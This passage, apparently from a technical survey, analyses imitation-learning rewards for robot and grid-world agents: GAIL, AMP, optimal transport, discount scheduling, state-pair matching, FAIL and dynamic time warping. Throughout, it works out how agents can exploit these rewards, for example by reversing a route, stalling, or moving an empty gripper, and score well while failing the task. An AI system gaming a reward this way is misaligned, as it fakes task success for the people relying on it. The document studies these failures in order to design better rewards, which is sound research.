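where each E is an average over data from that source. The agent treats log D(s, a) as a cost. To lower it, the agent has to move towards pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. The two networks take turns: the policy produces new trajectories, the discriminator updates on them, and the policy then updates against the new discriminator. When the discriminator is ideal, the objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two visit distributions. This is a measure of difference that is zero only if they are identical.

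Burnwal and colleagues describe a variant that is easier to compute by hand. The classifier's output is now high for the demonstrator's data, and the reward is the logarithm of the odds it gives that the data came from the demonstrator. For states alone, an ideal classifier gives

r(s) = log(ρ_demo(s) / ρ_agent(s))

so the agent earns more in states that it visits less often than the demonstrator did. With plain averages in place of the discounted distributions, every room has a share of 1/4 on both the demonstrated route and the reverse route. The ratio is 1, and the reward is 0 at every step of either route. On the shortcut A, D, D, D, the agent spends 3/4 of its time in D and earns log(1/3), or about −1.1, at each of the three steps there. This penalizes the agent for staying too long in D, not for arriving without the key. It can escape the penalty by going on from D to C and then B,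 which turns the shortcut into the reverse route.

A discriminator can also work without actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) uses one to compare distributions of state transitions, or pairs of successive states (s_t, s_{t+1}). *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of input to teach simulated figures a style of movement. Its discriminator learns to distinguish the figure's motion from the motion in a collection of unlabelled clips. A separate task reward, such as one for forward progress along an obstacle course, sets the figure's goal.

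AMP has no phase variable tying the figure to a clip, so one policy can learn from many clips. An earlier adversarial method that kept the phase could learn only one motion per policy. AMP is meant for tasks where the order of the clips does not matter. For example, a figure on an obstacle course should jump when it reaches a gap, regardless of what comes before or after a jump in the recordings. Pairs of successive states still preserve some of the order within a movement, since the step from A to D, for instance, never occurs in the demonstration.

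*MimicKit* (Peng, 2025), which describes a software library that includes both DeepMimic and AMP, reports that distribution-matching methods are more likely than time-indexed ones to settle on a poor solution, especially when the motion is fast and acrobatic. AMP may therefore reproduce such motions less closely than DeepMimic does. Distribution-matching methods also can't end an episode when the figure strays from the reference pose, because the policy isn't synchronized with a reference.

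### Rewards from optimal transport

A discriminator gives little guidance when the agent's states barely overlap with the demonstrator's, which is common early in training. Zhu and colleagues explain that the discriminator can then separate the two sets almost perfectly, and its output hardly changes as the agent gets closer. Suppose the agent spends all its time at one point and the demonstrator at another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of difference, is infinite however near the points are. The optimal transport cost is the distance between the points, so it falls as the agent moves closer.

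Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, explain optimal transport with piles of earth. Each of the agent's T frames is a pile of mass 1/T, and each of the demonstration's T′ frames is a hole with room for 1/T′. All the earth has to go into the holes, and a pile may be split between several of them. The weight w_ij in the alignment is the amount that goes from pile i to hole j. Optimal transport chooses the weights to

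minimise Σ_i Σ_j w_ij c(s_i, s′_j)

subject to

Σ_j w_ij = 1/T for every agent frame i

Σ_i w_ij = 1/T′ for every demonstration frame j

w_ij ≥ 0

The minimum is the *transport cost*, W. With the best alignment w* as the weights, the usual weighted reward charges each agent frame for the earth that leaves it:

r_i = −Σ_j w*_ij c(s_i, s′_j)

These rewards add up to −W, so an agent that maximises their undiscounted sum is minimising the transport cost.

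The constraint on the holes keeps the agent from ignoring parts of the demonstration. If every agent frame could be matched to the nearest demonstration frame, the shortcut A, D, D, D would match perfectly, because A and D occur in the demonstration. Under optimal transport, some of the earth from D has to go to the holes at B and C, and the distance it moves lowers the agent's reward.

Exact solutions are slow to compute for long recordings, because the time grows roughly as N³ log N with N frames on each side. Most implementations therefore add an entropy term that favours spreading the weights out. This allows them to use the Sinkhorn algorithm, a faster iterative method whose time per iteration grows as N². The spreading blurs the alignment, and without a correction even a perfect match receives a penalty.

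Besides being slow to compute, the rewards aren't available until the episode is over, because the best destination for one pile depends on all the others. Dadashi and colleagues avoid the wait with a greedy method, PWIL, which moves each pile as soon as it appears into the nearest holes that still have room. The resulting alignment satisfies the same constraints but may not have the lowest cost, so its cost is an upper bound on W. In their three-frame example, the greedy alignment has a cost of 7 and the best one has a cost of 5, because the second frame takes a hole that would have been better used for the third.

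### Why the order drops out

The transport problem does not use time. The indices i and j label the frames, but the formulas would be the same if the frames were labeled in any other order.

Shuffling the frames of an agent's run doesn't change its alignment cost. If we shuffle the rows of the original run's best alignment in the same way, every frame keeps its weights, so all the sums are still correct and the total cost is the same. The shuffled run's minimum cost is therefore no higher than the original's. Reversing the shuffle shows that it is no lower either, so the two are equal. Adding an entropy term doesn't change this, because the term depends only on the sizes of the weights. The proof works for any distance that compares one frame with one frame, so a better image network won't restore the order unless the images themselves reveal it.

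*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. In the demonstration (o₁, o₁, o₂), the demonstrator stays in the first state for a step and then moves to the second. An agent that produces (o₁, o₂, o₁) moves to the second state and comes back. Each sequence has two frames of o₁ and one of o₂, so the agent's transport cost is zero. If o₂ shows a cup on a shelf, the agent gets full reward for putting the cup up and taking it down again.

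PWIL's reward depends somewhat on order, because each frame can only be matched to demonstrated states that earlier frames haven't used up. But if the agent visits exactly the demonstrated states, each frame matches its own demonstrated state at distance zero, regardless of when it occurs. A version of PWIL that compared only rooms would therefore also give the reverse route a perfect score.

Huey and colleagues explain the general problem in terms of *Markovian moments*. A moment is an average of some feature f, and it is Markovian if f depends on a single frame. Over a run of T steps, such an average is

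(1/T) Σ_t f(s_t) = Σ_s p(s) f(s)

The right-hand side depends on the run only through the visit distribution p. Any feature of the current state, such as whether the agent is in D, how far it is from A or how bright the image is, therefore has the same average on the demonstrated route as on the reverse route. The statement "the agent was in B before D" is true of one route and false of the other, so no formula based on these averages can express it. A feature of the history can express it. If f is 1 when the agent is in D and has already visited B, and 0 otherwise, then f averages 1/4 on the demonstrated route and 0 on the reverse route.

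An optimal transport reward might seem to escape this argument, because the alignment depends on the whole run. Huey and colleagues point out that it still matches only Markovian moments, and a duality theorem that Zhu and colleagues state shows why. If c is a metric, then

W = max_g [Σ_s p_agent(s) g(s) − Σ_s p_demo(s) g(s)]

where the maximum is over functions g whose values at two frames never differ by more than the distance between those frames. The transport cost is thus the largest gap between agent and demonstrator in the average of any such single-frame feature. When the visit distributions agree, every gap is zero.

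### Scoring the four rooms

Let the distance be 0 between a room and itself and 1 between any two different rooms. The transport cost is then the agent's total surplus of time:

W = Σ_s max(0, p_agent(s) − p_demo(s))

The agent's time in a room matches at no cost, up to the share of time the demonstrator spent there. Any surplus has to be matched to the demonstrator's time in a different room, at a cost of 1 per unit of mass.

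| Behaviour | Rooms visited | Opens the chest? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated route | A, B, C, D | Yes | 0 |
| The same at half speed | A, A, B, B, C, C, D, D | Yes | 0 |
| Reverse route | A, D, C, B | No | 0 |
| Route that skips C | A, B, A, D | Yes | 1/4 |
| Long stay in A | A, A, A, A, A, B, C, D | Yes | 3/8 |
| Long stay in D | A, B, C, D, D, D, D, D | Yes | 3/8 |
| Shortcut | A, D, D, D | No | 1/2 |

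The reverse route is an exploit because it fails at the task but gets more reward than three behaviours that open the chest. When distance is measured by the number of doorways, its cost is still 0, and the cost of each of those three is 1/2.

When the agent stays too long in A, it still visits every room in the right order, but it spends 5/8 of its time in A, where the demonstrator spent 1/4. Its penalty is the surplus, 3/8. The reward ignores order and uniform slowdowns, but it is sensitive to how the agent divides its time between states, even when a different division does not harm the task. Using this reward to make an agent robust to timing differences therefore protects only against uniform slowdowns.

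The penalty for a pause grows with its length. With nine extra steps in A, the correct run lasts 13 steps and receives a penalty of about 0.52. An agent that splits 13 steps between A and D, with at least four in each, never picks up the key but receives a penalty of 0.5. A correct run with a long enough pause therefore scores worse than the shortcut.

An agent that finishes early has the same problem. Huey and colleagues note that in most robotics tasks the robot should stay at the final subgoal after completing the others. But if it arrives early and stays, as in the long stay in D, the reward penalizes the extra time it spends there.

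Pauses in the recording also affect the reward. If the demonstrator had hesitated in A for five steps before continuing through B, C and D, an agent that went straight through the rooms would receive a penalty of 3/8. To earn the full reward, it would have to spend 5/8 of its time in A. One of the Stick-Push demonstrations that Huey and colleagues used contains long pauses before the robot picks up the stick, so an agent that matched that demonstration's visit distribution would learn to wait too.

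### A reward that depends on the rest of the run

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, but under optimal transport it can also depend on what the agent does later.

The shortcut and the reverse route both begin with A and then D. On the reverse route, the agent goes on to C and B, so its visit to D at step 2 matches the demonstrator's visit to D and has a cost of 0. On the shortcut, the agent stays in D for the remaining two steps, and the three frames of D share a cost of 1/2, which is 1/6 for step 2 if split equally. The cost of step 2 therefore differs between the two runs, even though the state, the action and everything the agent had done up to that point are the same.

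Fu and colleagues observe the same thing in two robot trajectories that share their first two transitions and then diverge. They suggest that this can make training less stable. The learning algorithm estimates how good an action is from the rewards that follow it, and the rewards that follow the same early action change as the agent's later behaviour changes.

PWIL reduces the problem because its rewards depend only on what the agent has already done. On the shortcut, the first step at D has no penalty and the two later steps there have a penalty of 1/4 each, so the agent is penalized at the steps where it overstays. Adversarial rewards also vary, but because the discriminator keeps changing along with the policy.

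### Late rewards without the early steps

So far, the exploits have depended on the agent visiting every demonstrated state. In many robot tasks the agent can't do this in the wrong order, because it can't reach the later states without completing the earlier steps. For example, a robot can't hold a ball over a basket until it has picked up the ball. But it can hold its empty gripper over the basket, which may look much the same in an image.

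Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, found this behaviour in a simulated task where a robot arm has to grasp a basketball and drop it into a basket. They used an optimal transport reward on camera images, with a standard image network to measure the distance between frames. The agent soon learned to grasp the ball when they gave it only the first part of the demonstration. Given the whole demonstration, it instead swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved the empty gripper to the basket.

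The rewards from the later steps caused this. While exploring, the agent sometimes lifted the ball, which earned it more in the first few steps than pushing the ball away. But it usually dropped the ball soon afterwards or failed to carry it to the basket, losing the reward for the rest of the motion. The agent therefore learned to favour pushing the ball away and rarely tried lifting it again. Liu and colleagues call this property of the task *progress dependency*, meaning that the agent has to master earlier behaviour before it can properly learn what comes later. Hand-written rewards usually avoid the problem by giving nothing for reaching the basket unless the robot is holding the ball.

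The same thing can happen in the four rooms. An agent that goes first to B for the key, but hasn't yet learned where to take it, might wander through A, B, A, B, which has a cost of 1/2. An agent that goes first to D and continues round the ring has a cost of 0. Given these costs, a learning algorithm will favour going to D first.

A robot that completes the basket shot should match the demonstration better than one that waves an empty gripper, so the sweep is probably a failure of learning rather than an exploit. In the four rooms, by contrast, an agent that has learned the reverse route cannot earn a higher reward by taking any other route.

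A real task can resemble the four rooms if the image network misses the object that matters. In the Hand-insert task, a robot has to place a brown block in a hole. Fu and colleagues show an agent that moved its arm to the hole but left the block behind. They attribute this to the block's colour, which is so close to the table's that the network sometimes fails to register the block. When that happens, an arm without the block earns as much reward as an arm with it. They also show agents that copied the arm's motion without grabbing the handle of a door or picking up the stick in Stick-Push.

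### Automatic discount scheduling

Liu and colleagues responded to progress dependency by changing the discount factor, not the reward. The reward at step i has weight γ^(i−1), so a small γ makes late rewards almost irrelevant. At first, the agent has little reason to do anything but imitate the beginning of the demonstration. As it masters the beginning, the discount factor rises and later rewards matter more.

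The schedule needs an estimate of how far the agent has got. For each agent frame, a program finds the index of the nearest demonstration frame, which gives a sequence such as

1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7

It then finds the longest strictly increasing subsequence, which need not be contiguous. In this example, that is 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, which has length 5. A long increasing subsequence means the agent is moving through the demonstration in the right direction, even if some frames match badly.

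Progress is a number k, meaning that the agent can follow the first k steps. After each new trajectory, the program compares the first k + 1 steps with the first k + 1 steps of each demonstration. It raises k by one if the longest increasing subsequence is at least 0.9 times as long as the shortest one between any two demonstrations. The new discount factor is

γ = α^(1/k), with α = 0.2

so that every reward after step k has a weight of at most 0.2. For k = 10 this gives a discount factor of about 0.85, and for k = 100 about 0.98.

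In basketball, the discount factor rose and then stayed level while the agent was learning to grasp and lift the ball. In a task where the robot fits a ring over a peg, it levelled off at the fitting step. The method seems to work because it can hold the discount factor steady while the agent learns a difficult step. It did better than any of four constant discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99, and generally better than two schedules that raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 at a preset rate. It had the highest final success rate in seven of nine simulated tasks. Choosing α still involves a trade-off, since smaller values helped when the difficult step came early, as in basketball, and larger ones helped when it came late, as with the ring.

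The progress test brings back some of the restrictions of a time-indexed reward. It compares the first k + 1 steps of the agent's run with the same number of steps in the demonstration, so the two must move at about the same speed. Suppose all the demonstrations in the four rooms are A, B, C, D. An agent at half speed is still in A after two steps, so its longest increasing subsequence has length 1, below the required 1.8. It would never get past k = 1, however faithfully it followed the route. Setting the threshold also requires at least two demonstrations to compare with each other, and Liu and colleagues had ten.

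Unlike the transport reward, the test takes order into account. When distance is measured in doorways, an agent on the reverse route fails the test at the second step, and the discount factor stays low. But the discount factor only changes how much each reward counts, and every reward on the reverse route is already 0, the highest possible. Automatic discount scheduling can help an agent find a good behaviour that scores higher than the alternatives, but it can't make the demonstrated route score higher than the reverse one under this reward.

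## When the environment forces the right order

The reverse route in the four rooms depends on the door between A and D. Without that door, an agent could reach the chest only by going through B and C, and it would pick up the key on the way even though the reward ignores order. Many robot tasks force the order in a similar way, which is a large part of why distribution matching often works.

### Where visits come from

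An agent is in a state either because it started there or because it moved there from a state it was already visiting. Zhu and colleagues compare this to the conservation of mass. For the discounted visit distribution, it gives

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The probability of starting in s is p₀(s), the share of time the agent spends taking action a′ in state s′ is ρ(s′, a′), and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that this action leads to s. This equation is the *flow constraint*, and every policy's visit distribution satisfies it.

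Suppose the four rooms stood in a row and the doors opened only forwards. No agent starts in D and the only way in is from C, so an agent that spends time in D must also have spent time in C, and before that in B. The number of steps in each room then determines the whole run. If an agent spends two steps in A, one in B, three in C and two in D, it must have gone A, A, B, C, C, C, D, D. It can still lose reward by pausing, but it can't visit the rooms in the wrong order.

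On the ring, the agent can enter D from A as well as from C, so the flow constraint allows both directions. Burnwal and colleagues describe an expert who moves clockwise round a circle and a learner who moves counter-clockwise, with identical visit distributions. The distributions match exactly when both circle endlessly and visits are measured by the undiscounted definition in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), which takes the limit of the average share of time as the run gets longer.

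A branching environment can also force the order if only one path leads to each state, because an agent that reaches the last state must have passed through all the earlier ones. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a family of environments with 2^H − 1 states, the size of a full binary tree with H levels. The number of trial runs that any algorithm needs to reliably find a near-optimal policy grows as 2^H without a demonstration, but only in proportion to H with one recording of the expert's observations.

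### Recovering a policy from its visits

If the recording includes actions, a visit distribution can reveal the direction of travel even on the ring. The share of time an agent spends taking action a in state s is ρ(s, a) = ρ(s) π(a|s), so

π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / ρ(s)

wherever ρ(s) is above zero. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that any nonnegative table ρ(s, a) that satisfies the flow constraint is the visit distribution of the policy this formula gives. The policy is *stationary*, meaning that it chooses each action based on the current state alone. They also proved that no other stationary policy has the same distribution, which is the result that Ho and Ermon use for GAIL.

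On the demonstrated route, the agent moves clockwise in A, B and C and stays in D. On the reverse route, it moves counter-clockwise in A, D and C and stays in B. The two routes share no state-action pair. Comparing state-action pairs instead of states alone therefore raises their *total variation distance*, the surplus of time used to score the four rooms in the previous section, from 0 to its maximum of 1.

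This guarantee requires recorded actions, states that contain all the relevant history, and a nearly exact match. A video has no recorded actions, so the distance between the two routes is 0 again.

Missing history can cause failure even when the actions are available. Suppose a hallway H connects a cupboard X, which contains a tool, to a workbench Y. The demonstrator fetches the tool and then uses it, going H, X, H, Y, H. The demonstrator leaves H once for X and once for Y, so if the state records only location, the recovered policy chooses X or Y with equal probability each time the agent is in the hallway. Over two trips, the agent takes each action as often as the demonstrator on average, but it goes to X and then to Y only a quarter of the time.

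An agent that always goes H, Y, H, X, H does even worse. It takes the same four actions as the demonstrator in every run, so it matches the distribution exactly, but it always reaches the workbench without the tool. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the agent's policy isn't stationary. Its choice in the hallway depends on where it has already been.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that for every policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same state-action distribution when the discount factor is below 1. The two policies may still produce different trajectories. In their example, one policy repeats an action n times and then stops, while its memoryless counterpart stops at random. If the task is to turn a screw exactly four times, then without discounting, the memoryless policy continues with probability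 4/5 at each step and makes exactly four turns in only 8% of runs.

An agent can also nearly match the demonstrator's distribution and still fail completely. Suppose a demonstrator in the four rooms goes through A, B and C and then waits in D for 97 steps. An agent that goes straight from A to D and waits there for 99 steps has a state-action distribution 0.03 away from the demonstrator's. An agent that waits in A for four extra steps before fetching the key and opening the chest is 0.04 away, so the agent that fails gets the better score.

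If the state also records whether the agent has the key, the distance for the shortcut rises from 0.03 to 1, while the distance for the success stays at 0.04. Including the relevant history in the state therefore also makes approximate matching safer. For a task reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on the state and action, a total variation distance of ε changes the expected return by at most ε/(1 − γ). This bound applies to success at the chest only if the state records the key.

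### How much order discounting reveals

A discounted distribution depends slightly on order even without actions, because earlier visits have more weight. On the demonstrated route, the agent visits B with weight γ and D with weight γ³, and on the reverse route these weights are swapped. Dividing by the total weight of the four steps gives a total variation distance of

(γ − γ³) / (1 + γ + γ² + γ³) = γ(1 − γ) / (1 + γ²)

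The table compares this with the distance for a correct run, A, A, B, C, D, in which the agent spends one extra step in A.

| Discount factor | Reverse route | One extra step in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.15 |

Discounting breaks the tie between the demonstrated route and the reverse route, but it doesn't remove the exploit. A one-step pause reduces the return more than reversing the route does at every discount factor between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a typical value for long tasks, the reduction is about thirty times as large. A low discount factor makes the return more sensitive to order, but it also gives late events almost no weight. At 0.5, all the steps after the tenth in an endless run have a combined weight of less than 0.001.

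In practice, even this weak signal is often missing. The optimal transport rewards in the previous section give every frame of a run the same weight. GAIL's theory uses discounted distributions, but the documentation for imitation, a software library that includes GAIL, lists no discount factor among the options of the adversarial trainer, which compares the samples. The library's GAIL example applies a discount factor of 0.95 only in the algorithm that trains the policy. The library also accepts demonstrations as separate transitions instead of whole trajectories. This suggests that the discriminator gives early and late samples equal weight.

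Discounting only the policy's return doesn't remove the exploit, because every reward on the reverse route is already the best possible. Automatic discount scheduling doesn't remove it either, for the same reason.

### Matching pairs of successive states

Comparing pairs of successive states, as AMP does, also captures some of the order. Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023) apply this to transport rewards in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*. They treat each pair (s_t, s_{t+1}) as one point, give all the pairs in a run equal weight, and calculate the optimal alignment between the agent's pairs and the expert's. They use pairs to enforce a local ordering.

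This is enough to separate the two directions of the ring. The demonstrated route contains the pairs AB, BC and CD, and the reverse route contains AD, DC and CB. With a distance of 0 between identical pairs and 1 between different ones, the reverse route now has the highest possible cost of 1.

Chang and colleagues tested whether the pairs mattered by replacing them with single states in five simulated locomotion tasks. The return fell by 34% for Walker2d, a two-legged walker, but changed by less than 1% in the other four. One likely reason is that simulator states usually include velocities, which show which way each part of the body is moving. A single video frame doesn't show this, so matching single states may be less safe for video than simulator results suggest.

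Chang and colleagues also found a strong correlation between their reward and the true task reward in every environment they checked. However, they produced the runs for this comparison by adding noise to the expert's policy. They didn't include fluent runs with the events in the wrong order, which are the most likely to be wrongly given a high reward.

Matching pairs also makes the reward depend partly on speed again. An agent that takes two steps per room produces AA, AB, BB, BC, CC, CD and DD. The four pairs in which it stays put don't occur in the demonstration, so its cost is 4/7, compared with 0 when the reward matched single states. Burnwal and colleagues point out that matching pairs assumes the imitator can make the same transitions as the expert. They suggest first working out which transitions the imitator can make, or going back to matching single states, if the two bodies move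 differently.

The penalty for staying put also creates a new exploit. Suppose an agent has eight steps, opens the chest at step 4 and waits there. Its last four pairs are DD, so its cost is 4/7, or about 0.57. Another agent goes A, B, C, B, C, B, C, B and never reaches the chest. Its path includes the demonstrated pair BC three times, and its cost is lower, at 11/21, or about 0.52.

In the hallway, a reward that compares pairs of consecutive states can't distinguish fetching the tool before using it from arriving at the workbench without it. This is because the trips H, X, H, Y, H and H, Y, H, X, H contain the same four transitions: H to X, X to H, H to Y and Y to H.

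Comparing three successive states would separate these two trips, because only the first contains the sequence X, H, Y. But if the agent spends two steps in the hallway at the start, middle and end of each trip, the trips also contain the same triples. The window has to be long enough to include both events, so the length needed depends on the agent's speed.

### Adding memory or time to the state

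A better solution for the hallway is to record in the state whether the agent has the tool. On the correct trip, the agent enters the hallway once without the tool and twice with it, and reaches the workbench with it. On the wrong trip, it enters the hallway twice without the tool and once with it, and reaches the workbench without it. The distributions of single states now differ by 0.4, so the reward can separate the trips without using actions or pairs.

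The same change removes the main exploit from the four rooms. If the state includes the key, the cost of the reverse route rises from 0 to 1/2, because the agent visits D and C without the key. The shortcut has a cost of 3/4. The three imperfect successes in the previous section still have costs of at most 3/8, so they score better than both failures. But the correct run with nine extra steps in A has a cost of about 0.52, so it still scores worse than the reverse route.

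To add the key to the state, the designer must know that the key matters and have some way to observe it in the demonstration. A camera may show whether a robot is holding a tool, but may not show whether the robot has already tightened a bolt or added an ingredient. A designer who can list all such facts may also find it easier to write a task reward, which would reduce the need for an imitation reward.

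The timestep is easier to record, and it also separates the two hallway trips. The demonstrator is at X at step 2 and at Y at step 4, while the other agent visits them in the opposite order. But the comparison depends on speed again. If the state consists of a room and a step number, an agent that takes two steps per room matches the four-step demonstration only at step 1, so its cost over eight steps is 7/8. An equally slow agent on the shortcut, A, A, D, D, D, D, D, D, also matches at step 4, which lowers its cost to 3/4 and makes the shortcut an exploit again.

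Giving the timestep to the policy without using it in the reward is safer. Huey and colleagues did this in Meta-world, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, where the policy received the percentage of total steps that had passed. An agent can then leave the hallway for X on its first visit and for Y on its second. This doesn't penalize a slow agent, but it also gives no extra reward for choosing the right order.

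### A separate distribution for each step

Adding the timestep to the state means comparing a separate distribution at each step. With a single demonstration, each distribution contains only one frame, so the reward is time-indexed. With several demonstrations, the reward can allow as much variation in timing as the demonstrators showed. If half of them are in room B at step 2 and the other half are still in room A, the agent should be in each room at step 2 in half of its episodes.

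Sun and colleagues developed a method of this kind called FAIL, or Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning. It learns a separate policy for each step, starting with the first. To learn the policy for step h, the program runs the policies it has already learned up to that point and then tries random actions. It uses the results to choose a policy whose next observations resemble the expert's observations at step h + 1. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone* (2024), which reuses FAIL, measures the mismatch at a step h by

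max_g [E_agent g(s_h) − E_demo g(s_h)]

where the maximum is over a set of test functions g that play the part of a discriminator. In the four rooms, an agent on the reverse route fails this comparison at step 2, because it is in D when the demonstrator is in B.

The set of test functions must be large enough to distinguish the agent's observations from the expert's. If it includes every bounded function, however, a finite sample may not be enough to recognise even a perfect imitator. Sun and colleagues proved this for environments with very many possible observations, where two samples from the same policy may have no observation in common.

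If the task cost depends only on the final observation and the finite set of test functions is suitable, the learned policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most H²(ε′ + ε), where H is the number of steps. The term ε′ comes from the limits of the test functions and ε from the limited number of samples. The upper bound on the number of trial runs needed grows roughly as H/ε². To keep H²ε fixed as tasks get longer, ε must shrink as 1/H², so this bound on runs grows roughly as H⁵.

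The experiments also suggest that long tasks are difficult for FAIL. Sun and colleagues compared it with a version of GAIL that used only observations, not actions. FAIL did much better on two 50-step reaching tasks that counted only success at the target, but GAIL did better in some settings on a 100-step swimming task. Sun and colleagues attribute FAIL's advantage on the reaching tasks to GAIL's use of average state distributions, which lose the order of the states. But the two methods also train their policies differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. It doesn't test changes of speed either, because the experts learned in the same simulated environments as the imitators.

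Even comparing each step separately doesn't always determine the order of events within a run. Suppose half the demonstrators fetch a red key at step 2 and open a red chest at step 4, while the other half fetch a blue key and open a blue chest. If the states record only the agent's position, an agent can match the distribution at every step by fetching each key half the time and always taking it to the wrong chest. If the state at step 4 also includes the colour of the key, the agent's distribution no longer matches.

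## Alignments that may stretch time but not reverse it

A reward can depend on the order of events without fixing when each one happens. Dynamic time warping (DTW) does this by considering only alignments that never move backwards in either sequence and choosing the one with the smallest total distance between matched elements. It comes from speech recognition, where two recordings of the same word may differ in speed from one syllable to the next.

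### How dynamic time warping works

Let c(i, j) be the distance between agent frame i and demonstration frame j. DTW fills in a table S(i, j), which holds the lowest cost of aligning the agent's first i frames with the demonstration's first j frames:

S(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{S(i − 1, j − 1), S(i − 1, j), S(i, j − 1)}

The three terms in the minimum correspond to the permitted ways to reach the pair (i, j). Either both sequences advance by one frame, or only the agent's does, or only the demonstration's does. Neither sequence can move backwards, so the alignment preserves the order of the frames.

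The table starts from S(0, 0) = 0, with infinity everywhere else in row 0 and column 0, so the alignment must begin by pairing the two first frames. The total cost is the entry for the two last frames, so they are paired too. Every frame in between has at least one partner and may have many. Each pair has a weight of 1, and the usual weighted reward for an agent frame is the negative sum of its pairs' costs.

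The table below is for the reverse route A, D, C, B. The distance between two rooms is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are different. Rows show the agent's rooms, and columns show the demonstration's.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **D** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **C** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cost, in the bottom right corner, is 2. The agent's visits to A and C match the demonstrator's, but its visit to D comes too early to match and its visit to B too late. The shortcut A, D, D, D also costs 2, because it has no good match for the demonstration's B and C. The route A, B, A, D, which opens the chest without entering C, costs 1.

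The demonstrated route has a DTW distance of 0, as does any run that goes through the four rooms in order, at any pace. Nine extra steps in A made a correct run score worse than both failures under optimal transport, but they add nothing to the DTW distance. In *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024) chose DTW because its distance is zero when two trajectories follow the same path at different speeds. They argue that in robot tasks the path often matters more than the speed.

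### Stalling

DTW tolerates pauses because any number of agent frames can share one demonstration frame. For the same reason, an agent can stop halfway through the task and lose little reward.

Suppose an agent goes from A to B and stays there for the rest of the episode. All its frames in B match the demonstration's B with no penalty. The demonstration's C and D must each be matched to an agent frame, but one each is enough, so the total penalty is 2 however long the episode lasts.

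An agent that goes on to C and D pays nothing if it matches them perfectly. In practice the match is rarely perfect, since the gripper may be at a slightly different angle or an object a little to one side. Let the mismatch cost 0.3 per step in C and D. An agent that spends one step each in A, B and C and the rest of an H-step episode in D pays

0.3(H − 2)

At eight steps this is 1.8, less than what the agent loses by stalling. At nine steps it is 2.1, so from then on the agent earns more by stalling in B than by opening the chest promptly.

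An agent can still do better than stalling by waiting in B until two steps before the end, and only then going through C to D. Its total penalty is just 0.6, and it opens the chest. DTW therefore favours leaving the rest of the task until the last moment. But this is harder to learn than stopping, and discounting removes almost all of its advantage. Huey and colleagues trained their robot-arm policies with a discount factor of 0.9 on episodes of 125 or 175 steps. At that rate, a penalty at step 125 has a weight of about two millionths, so the stalled agent loses almost nothing by missing C and D. The prompt agent is penalised for its mismatch from step 3 onwards, a discounted total of about 2.4. Even if the prompt agent's match were perfect, its return would be only a few millionths higher than the stalled agent's, too small a difference for a learning algorithm to detect reliably.

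A sparse demonstration can cause stalling even when the agent matches every frame exactly. Huey and colleagues give a grid-world counterexample in which a learner stuck at the second demonstration frame gets the same DTW reward as one that completes the task. The learner moves one cell at a time, but the demonstration can jump several cells between frames, so a learner that makes progress has to cross cells that match neither frame.

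Suppose the last two demonstration frames are four cells apart in a straight corridor. The three cells between them are at distances 1, 2 and 1 from the nearer frame, so crossing the gap adds a total distance of 4. Staying at the earlier frame also adds 4, because only the agent's last frame has to match the final position. If the frames are five cells apart, crossing adds 6 and staying adds 5. Speeding up a recording by dropping frames creates gaps like these.

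Huey and colleagues also trained an agent with the DTW reward on Lever-pull, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to pull up a lever. The agent stalled at an intermediate point of the demonstration. They describe stalling as a local minimum but don't compare the agent's return with that of a successful run, so this case doesn't show whether the agent had found an exploit or had simply failed to learn the rest of the task.

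### Loosening the endpoints

In the four rooms, DTW penalizes stalling only because it must pair the last frames, and some versions drop that requirement. Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics*, trained simulated flies, newts and silkmoths to move like recorded ones. Their reward uses the smallest cumulative distance over all the recorded states, so the alignment may end before the recording does. With this reward, an agent in the four rooms could stay in A for the whole episode without penalty. The simulated animals had a reason to keep moving because they also earned a task reward for reaching a target.

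An alignment can also leave the ends of the agent's run unmatched, instead of the demonstration's. *MOSS-ChatV* (2025) uses a reward based on *subsequence DTW* to train a model to reason about videos, because this variant doesn't penalize exploratory segments outside the best alignment. A robot could benefit from the same tolerance while it searches for an object. But if the reward ignores everything after the best-matching stretch, a robot that puts a cup on a shelf can take it down again without losing reward.

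These weaknesses matter less when DTW only measures the result of training. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, grade finished policies by

max{0, 1 − DTW / η}

where η is 20 for a robot arm and 100 for walking robots. The policies don't train on this score, so they have no incentive to stall for it, and Wen and colleagues report task performance separately.

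### A softer minimum

Under ordinary DTW, a tiny change in one frame distance can switch the cheapest alignment to a different path through the table, and the rewards of many steps change with it. *Soft-DTW* replaces the minimum in the recurrence with a smooth approximation:

softmin(z₁, z₂, z₃) = −σ log(exp(−z₁/σ) + exp(−z₂/σ) + exp(−z₃/σ))

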